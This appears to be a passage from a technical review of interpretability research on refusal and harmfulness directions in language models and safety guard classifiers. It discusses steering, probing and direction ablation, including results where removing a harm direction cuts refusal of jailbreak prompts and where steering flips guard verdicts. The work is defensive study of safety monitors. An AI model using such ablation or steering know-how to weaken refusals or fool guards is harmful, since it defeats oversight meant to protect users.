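A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose refusal depends on one vector g. Any direction that has a positive inner product with g then promotes refusal, and so does any mixture of such directions with positive weights. Five basis vectors at right angles could each have a cosine of about 0.45 with g. Such a cone is an example of the non-uniqueness that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe.

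Wollschläger and colleagues show that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because removing one can change how much of the other is present in later layers. They therefore use a stricter test, and call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that affect refusal pass this test, though those found later affect it less. This is better evidence than right angles of several routes to refusal, as in the guard model that detects harm both by topic and by the objects named. The routes could still lead to one final decision, since the test covers only how the directions affect each other.

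In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse disguised harmful requests. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations before training to those after, and split the change into orthogonal components. The largest component predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to features of the request such as fictional framing or role-play. In one worked example, a component that responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" contributed negatively to the main refusal component.

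An ordinary probe for refusal had a cosine similarity near zero with all of these components, yet at each layer the best of the first 100 components predicted refusal almost as well as the probe. Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe combines several features into one vector. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by accuracy makes this result more likely, so the result supports their conclusion only weakly.

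Different refusal directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the directions share, alongside other features that shape the style of the refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that the direction for refusing harmful requests is consistent across tasks.

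### Harm directions by category

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and treated the resulting directions as spanning a subspace of harmfulness.

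The most detailed comparison is Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi's *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, which follows seven categories of harmful prompts through 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) of OLMo 3 7B. Each category's direction is the mean activation at layer 15 on 1,000 harmful prompts from that category, minus the mean on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A general harm direction pools all seven categories in equal shares.

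The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violations were furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Most of this arrangement was in place early in pretraining, and chat training only moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm.

Some of the similarity probably comes from the datasets. All seven directions subtract Alpaca prompts, so any difference in format between Alpaca and the harmful dataset makes all seven more alike. The arrangement was also partly visible at step 0, when the model's weights were random and it had learned nothing about harm.

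Even if the shared part is real, averaging over categories dilutes what is specific to each one. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5. The average over seven categories has a cosine of 0.76 with each, although it contains only a seventh of each specific part. If a guard judged privacy violations by the privacy-specific part alone, the average would have a seventh of the privacy direction's effect on those verdicts. Researchers can check for this by computing a direction from six categories and steering the guard on the seventh. Most safety datasets also have more prompts for some categories than others, so the average leans towards the most common harms.

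### Do the directions last through training?

A direction that the model relies on would plausibly keep predicting harm as training continues. An earlier draft of *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* tested this by computing the general harm direction at one checkpoint and measuring its AUROC at all the others.

| Direction computed | Where it separated harmful from harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| At step 0 | Poorly at early checkpoints, well at later ones |
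| At 1,000 or 10,000 steps | Well during pretraining, worse after chat training |
| From about 80,000 steps on | Well in later pretraining and after chat training |
| After chat training | Well from about 80,000 steps on |

The directions that carried over still changed during training. Cosine similarity fell between early pretraining, late pretraining and chat training, with the largest single change at the start of chat training. As with rewording, a direction can rotate considerably and still separate the same prompts.

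Two of the controls make the transfer less impressive, because the transfer tests used the original wording. On the original test prompts, directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher even at step 0, before any training, which must come from the words in the prompts. When a language model rewrote the prompts in different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed high for violence and privacy. An untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline for any harm probe, since its score can't depend on a concept of harm.

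The other control assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random before computing the direction. Over 20 runs the average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but at later checkpoints individual runs were far above or below that. Once a model's activations for two datasets are far apart, a slight imbalance in the random labels is enough to produce a direction that separates the datasets. A high AUROC at another checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the same feature there.

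Pace and colleagues also steered the finished chat model with directions from six checkpoints. Directions from the start of training made its output incoherent. Those from about 100,000 steps on changed the refusal rate modestly, as intended, and those from after chat training had much larger effects. On a mix of harmful and harmless questions, steering towards harm could raise the refusal rate from about 31% to nearly 100%, while steering away from harm lowered it only a little. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* suggests that harm is only one of the things that lead to refusal, which agrees with the patching results in the same model family. The paper also acknowledges that refusal is only a proxy for judgement. Asking the steered model whether each request was harmful, as in the inversion task, would have measured judgement directly.

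### Using a guard model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues' design would work in a guard model, with the guard's verdict in place of refusal. Harm and verdict can be separated only with requests the guard misjudges, either harmful ones it passes or harmless ones it flags, because the two match whenever it judges correctly. The comparison would use activations at both the last token of the request and the token where the guard gives its label.

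When the vision-language judges were wrong, their activations at the final token followed their verdicts, so a guard's activations there probably would too. If the guard's activations at the end of the request instead grouped by actual harm, those activations would contain information that its verdict didn't use. Testing this would require the same mix of wordings in the guard's mistakes as in its correct cases. Qwen3Guard mostly misses indirect requests, so comparing its hits and misses without this control would again measure explicitness along with the verdict.

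## When does a steering result from text generation hold for classification?

Most steering results come from models that generate text. They hold for a classifier only if the same steering moves its verdict score far enough to change the verdict on the inputs that matter. A direction can make a chat model noticeably more cautious without changing any of a classifier's labels, and steering too weak to notice in generated text can still flip every verdict close to the threshold.

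### One decision or many

When a chat model writes an answer, researchers usually add the steering direction at every new token. Each addition slightly changes the odds of the next token, which then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If steering gets the model to begin with "Be careful", the rest of the answer will tend to stay cautious even if the steering stops.

Steering can affect generated text more than a classifier's label because a small change in probability accumulates over many sentences in generation but applies only once in classification. Suppose a chat model has a 2% chance of starting a warning at each of 20 sentences, so about 33% of its answers contain a warning. Steering that adds 0.95 to the log-odds raises the chance per sentence to 5% and the share of answers with a warning to 64%. Adding the same 0.95 to the verdict score of a guard model that gives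 an input a 2% probability of being unsafe also raises that probability to 5%, but the label is still "safe".

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, doesn't remove this difference. A hundred-token answer requires a hundred choices, and if two tokens are nearly tied at any one of them, a small change can switch which is picked and alter the text that follows.

A guard that outputs a label reads the whole input, produces a score at one position and stops, so its output doesn't feed back into its input. The researcher still has to choose where to steer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues steered once, at the final token, while Karne steered at every prompt token in eight layers. Qwen3Guard's streaming version makes a new decision at each token of a response, but it doesn't write the response, so its output doesn't feed back either.

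Guards that reason before they give a label, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, combine text generation with classification. Steering can change the label directly or by changing the reasoning. Steering the reasoning tokens and the label token separately would distinguish these two effects. When Yuan and Vlachos did this with a small Llama model, the whole effect came from steering the label token.

### When a push flips a verdict

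As before, g stands for the verdict score's sensitivities to the activation. For a small push αd,

change in z ≈ α g · d

A safe verdict flips to unsafe only if this change exceeds the input's margin, which is the threshold minus the score. If the margin is 3 and g · d is 2, the strength α must exceed 1.5. If g · d is close to zero, no reasonable strength will flip the verdict.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measurement for image classifiers as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), and Nejadgholi and colleagues later adapted it to abusive language. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", for example, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate striped textures from random images, took a vector from it, and calculated how fast the zebra score rises as an image's activation moves along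 that vector. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive. Any random set of images also yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the effect. A concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every image gets the maximum score of 1. In a linear probe, g is the same for every input, so the score is 0 or 1 for practically any vector, including a random one. TCAV also measures the effect on one class at a time, whereas a guard's verdict depends on the difference between two logits. A change that adds 1 to the "unsafe" logit and 2 to the "safe" logit has a positive effect on "unsafe" but still moves the verdict towards safe. A better test for a guard is to differentiate the verdict score itself and compare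 the size of the effect with the inputs' margins.

The formula is exact only for very small pushes, but it can be roughly right over the natural distance. In Qwen2.5-VL, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues moved the final token's activation part of the way from its value on the unsafe input to its value on the safe one. The two images of a pair typically differ by 8.6 in verdict score. If the score changed in proportion to the distance moved, and the two inputs were equally far from the threshold, recovery would follow the first row of this table:

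| | A quarter of the way | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted recovery | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Measured, image pairs | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Measured, text pairs | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The fit is close enough to explain why weak steering seems to have so little effect. It moves the score a quarter of the way, but most inputs stay on the same side of the threshold.

### When steering only moves the threshold

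If g · d has the same value for every input, steering has the same effect as moving the threshold. In an example with five inputs and a threshold of 0, an even push adds 2 to every score, while an uneven push adds 0.5 to the safe inputs and 2.5 to the unsafe ones.

| Input | True label | Score | After even push | After uneven push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | −4 | −2 | −3.5 |
| B | Safe | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
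| C | Unsafe | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | Unsafe | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| E | Unsafe | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| *Flag rate* | | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| *AUROC* | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |

The even push doubles the flag rate, but unsafe input C still scores below safe input B, so the AUROC stays at 5/6. An even push of 1.2 would flip only B, because B is closest to the threshold. The order in which verdicts flip therefore depends on each input's distance from the threshold and isn't evidence of which inputs contain the concept.

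An uneven push changes how the classifier ranks requests, which moving the threshold can't do. We can't tell from Karne's experiment whether the push was even or uneven, because it steered only harmful requests.

### Graded ratings and forced choices

Studies of generated text often measure a graded outcome. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. As they increased the steering strength, the average rating for the behaviour rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. On such a scale, a rise from 40 to 55 is a clear effect of steering. A change of similar size inside a guard may leave its label the same, and the researcher would then miss the effect unless they also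 recorded the verdict score.

Strong steering affects a yes/no verdict differently from generated text. In the vision-language judges of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, peak recovery was 1.01 to 1.10 at the natural strength and 1.02 to 1.22 at four times that strength, with no decline. This is partly because a probability can't rise above 1, and partly because comparing two logits always gives a verdict, however much the steering has damaged the rest of the model's output. A guard's verdict therefore doesn't reveal oversteering the way a chat model's rambling text does. Checking the total probability of the two label tokens can partly make up for this.

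The type of outcome measured may also affect which directions look promising. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the two sides of the contrast were and how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio, which also accounts for the spread within each side, did predict steerability on multiple-choice questions. Bas and Novak's null result is weak evidence about guards because they used the final rating rather than the gain from steering, so a behaviour the model shows even without steering counts as a success.

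Multiple-choice results are mechanically much closer to classification than free-text results. The usual measure is the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer at a single position, which is already the score of a two-way classifier. The findings of Tan, Braun and their colleagues are therefore a better guide to what may happen in a guard than ratings of free text. Those findings include many questions on which steering lowered the intended answer's score.

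### From a verdict to free-form answers

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from classification to generation. They dropped the safety instruction and had the models answer the requests from their 60 image pairs as ordinary chat, once with the safe image and once with the unsafe one. The models wrote up to 96 tokens per answer. Using a direction taken only from text pairs, the team steered the models' activations towards "unsafe" at the handoff layer, at every position after the image and at every generated token. A judge model then decided whether each answer warned of a risk.

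| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44% | 42% | 53% |
| Verdict direction, twice the natural strength | 63% | 60% | 82% |
| Random direction of the same length | 48% | 47% | 46% |

Between 92% and 96% of the steered answers were coherent. Some of the new warnings named the actual hazard. For example, Gemma-3 recommended a cracked helmet for a downhill bike run without steering, but with steering it told the user not to wear the helmet because it was damaged. The percentages are approximate because an author who labelled 100 answers without seeing the condition agreed with the judge on only 82.

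This is good evidence that one direction can affect both a verdict and free text in the same model at the same layer, but the two effects differ greatly in size. A single push at natural strength moved the verdict from unsafe to safe. In free text, pushing twice as hard at every token raised the share of warnings by 18 to 29 points. Someone who saw only the free-text result would have underestimated the direction's control over the verdict.

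The percentages also combine answers about safe and unsafe images. If warnings increased equally for both, steering made the models more cautious in general, which is the free-text equivalent of lowering a classifier's threshold. Reporting the results for safe and unsafe images separately would show whether this happened.

A direction that steers text generation won't necessarily steer a classifier. It may work mainly by favouring certain opening words, which then shape the rest of the answer. This can't happen in a safety classifier that outputs only a label, because no text follows the label.

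### Errors that a probe can detect and steering does not correct

Steering along a direction that separates a model's right decisions from its wrong ones may not correct the wrong ones, because methods that detect a concept well often don't steer well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared many methods for detection and steering in two Gemma-2 models. Methods that read activations, such as difference-in-means, were the best at detecting concepts, but prompting the model steered it better than every method that edits activations.

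The largest reported gap comes from medicine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B and the medical model Steerling-8B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. Qwen's written responses recognised 65 of these 144 hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They then tried to correct the missed hazards in several ways:

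| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Detected-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 1, Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| The same contrast, layer 23, strength 1, Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
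| The same contrast, layer 23, strength 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The probe's success is less impressive than it looks because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only who wrote the text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The 98% and 45% are also different measures, and only one depends on a threshold. Part of the gap could therefore arise because the model ranks the cases fairly well but mentions an emergency only when the evidence is strong.

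The steering was also far from ideal. Basu and colleagues scaled the direction to length 1, so their strengths aren't tied to the size of the natural gap between detected and missed hazards. The best result came at the highest strength they tried. For probing, they averaged the activations over all input tokens. If they computed the layer-23 direction from the same averages, they took a direction from all the tokens and added it only to the last one. The gain of 15 hazards at strength 10 leaves out the harmless cases, so a push that simply made the model mention emergencies more often would give the same gain.

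*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied a subtler kind of error, in which a model gets a medical exam question wrong on one attempt but answers it correctly in at least six of ten. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B could barely distinguish these errors from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger class. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

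Steering with fixed directions in 29 configurations did not reliably improve performance on 1,273 test questions. In the three conditions that Liu reran with full text, between 38% and 56% of the answers changed, and they shifted towards one answer option, which eventually accounted for 33% to 52% of them. Steering made the model favour one letter regardless of the question, which is the multiple-choice equivalent of moving a classifier's threshold.

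The experiment also shows that the direction depends heavily on the token position it is taken from. A direction from the last token of the prompt had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.17 with the corresponding direction from the last token of the response. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicted the error only slightly better than chance (54.4% against 50%), presumably because the model hadn't made it yet. A guard that judges requests gives its verdict at the end of a prompt, so a direction averaged over finished responses may have little to do with the activation that sets the label. The direction also varied with sampling temperature, and vectors from two temperature settings had a cosine of 0.41.

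The most uniform failure is in *Detection Without Correction*, where Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, against false answers to trivia questions. They added the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers once, just before the first answer token, and tested six strengths. Steering corrected none of the false answers in any model at any strength.

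This result transfers poorly to classification because correcting a generated answer is much harder than switching a safety classifier to the other of two labels. To correct an answer about a capital city, the model has to produce the right name, which a direction for "probably wrong" doesn't contain. The exact zero is also a little suspicious. The models got roughly 2,400 answers wrong, so if the team steered all of these at six strengths, none of the more than 14,000 new answers was right, even by luck. Steering may hardly have changed the output. A control like Liu's, which showed that the same code could steer refusals, would help to rule this out.

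*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports a similar gap between steering and detection for safety. Under one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safety training, three chat models complied with an average of 41.1% of harmful requests. Contrastive steering lowered this to 40.7%, and steering with a probe's direction lowered it to 40.9%. Probes detected harmful responses with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.982, but in a different and larger model, so the steering and detection results are only loosely comparable.

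### When a guard's own verdict leaves out what its activations contain

The studies above measure whether a model's writing improves, and only one examines a guard's own score. *Agent Safety from Within* by Jiao and Anderson (2026) does so for guards that watch AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. An agent's action can be unsafe even if no message in the exchange sounds harmful, for example if the agent makes a payment when the user only asked it to review an invoice.

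To isolate this kind of risk, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action. The records differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which was missing some information in one of them. They then measured how often the unsafe record in a pair got the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The verdict scores of three guard models did no better than guessing, but a mean-difference direction inside the same guards ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the direction's accuracy fell to near chance, so it wasn't just responding to a shorter description.

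For harmful content, the guards' own scores ranked more than 70% of the pairs correctly. The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly orthogonal. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because directions from separate halves of the same pairs had cosines of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another.

The natural difference between two such records moves the activation along a readable direction, but the verdict score doesn't consistently change with it. This is the clearest case so far of a direction that can be read from a guard's activations but probably isn't used for its verdict. The lack of use is an inference, because the study read the activations without steering them. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last one, so steering in a late layer could have an effect that the natural signal never has.

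Jiao and Anderson trained a probe to use the lost information. It averaged an F1 of 80.7 on six agent benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best guard. When they left the test benchmark out of the training data, the simple probe reached 62.6 and the best guard 61.1. Much of the probe's advantage therefore depends on training on the test benchmark, though this doesn't affect the result on matched pairs.

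### A detector tested through a chat model's refusals

Researchers sometimes use a generation experiment as evidence about a classifier. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a detector that computes a harm direction at every layer of a chat model. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference between the class means for the variation within each class. HERALD then tracks how closely the last token's activation aligns with these directions from layer to layer. A small network classifies the input from seven summary statistics of this curve, such as its final value and the layer where it first becomes large. The average F1 on eight benchmarks was 86.3 with Llama-3.1-8B and 89.3 with OLMo2-7B.

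To show that the directions have a causal effect, they removed the harm direction at one layer and had the chat models respond to 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. The table gives the share of these prompts that the models still refused.

| Harm direction removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| At the layer where the curve rises fastest | 61.0% | 58.5% |
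| At layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| At layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the direction is more than a by-product of classification, which is reasonable for the chat models. The comparison with other layers shows that the choice of layer matters, but the experiment didn't test a random direction at the same layer, so it can't establish that the specific direction matters too. Ablating random directions had little effect in the vision-language judges, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the 34-point drop. But another meaningful direction might have had as large an effect.

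The experiment provides very little evidence about the detector. HERALD uses these directions by construction, because its only inputs are positions along them. We don't know which property of a prompt the directions track, and removing them from a chat model can't show this. The experiment measured refusal, and in the models tested so far, the direction for refusal differs from the direction for judging a request harmful. Removing a direction that tracks blunt wording might also lower refusals.

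Running HERALD on the altered activations would have been more informative. The removal sets the reading to zero at one layer, but on OLMo2 the reading at the last layer alone gives an F1 of 87.8. If later layers restore the component, HERALD would keep flagging prompts that the chat model now answers.

The paper also better tests whether the detector needs the harm directions, by replacing them with random ones. HERALD still reached an F1 of 77.2 on Llama and 79.9 on OLMo2, about nine points lower than with the harm directions. Harmful and harmless prompts apparently differ so much in their activations that almost any set of directions separates them fairly well.

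### Wrong direction or poor intervention?

A failed steering attempt doesn't show that a direction has no effect on a model's output. The intervention may have been too weak, applied at the wrong token or too simple. Roy and colleagues give this as one of two possible explanations for their own null result. The other is that their direction correlates with false answers but doesn't cause them.

Some evidence suggests that better interventions succeed where simple ones fail. Guan and colleagues also tried flow-based steering, a more elaborate learned method. With the same amount of training data, it lowered compliance under the jailbreak from 41.1% to 30.8%, while contrastive steering had almost no effect. Flow-based steering also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 20.5% to 28.1%. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders, which did badly in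 the comparison by Wu and colleagues, can outperform simple baselines.

In Liu's experiments, a small neural network trained to alter the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This is weak support because Liu tried about thirty interventions. If the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value as low as the 0.025 observed here about half the time by chance.

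In a guard, activation patching at the layer and token where steering failed can separate the two explanations. If copying the whole activation doesn't change the verdict either, steering was applied at the wrong layer or token. If copying flips the verdict but steering doesn't, the direction is missing something that the classifier uses. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that neither copying nor steering the final token had much effect in the layers before the handoff, but either one was enough to change the verdict after it.

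### What has to match

For a result from generation to count as evidence about a classifier, six things should match or hold.

| Condition | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Training a guard from a chat model can rotate its directions | Recompute the direction in the guard |
| Same layer | A direction can stand for safety at one layer and for the answer word a few layers later | Steer layer by layer, with the meanings of the answers swapped |
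| Same token position | Directions from prompts and from finished responses can be almost unrelated | Compute the direction where the guard gives its label |
| Same question | A direction may follow what an image shows and not whether the request is safe | Steer under the guard's own instruction, then under an unrelated one |
| Natural strength | A large push can flip a verdict by damaging the model | Use α = 1 and report the margins |
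| More than a threshold shift | All scores may rise together | Steer safe and unsafe inputs, and compare the AUROC |

The first condition is the hardest to meet with published results, which mostly come from chat models. A vector from a chat model can be added to a guard model's activations only if both models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Even then, it will rarely represent the same thing in both unless the guard was trained from that chat model or a closely related one. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are both closely related to chat models, so the comparison is possible for them.

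If the first five conditions are met, the classifier will probably respond to the direction. Only the sixth shows whether that response depends on the input. A shift that is the same for every input can be real, strong and repeatable, and still not help explain why the classifier flagged one request and passed another.

Researchers can check most of this with little compute before they steer the guard. Computing g takes one backward pass through the guard per input, so they can take a direction from a chat model and estimate g · d on thousands of safe and unsafe requests. If the values are near zero, the generation result probably doesn't hold for the guard. If they are large and nearly equal for safe and unsafe requests, steering will act like a lower threshold. If they are larger for unsafe requests, a full steering experiment is worth running.
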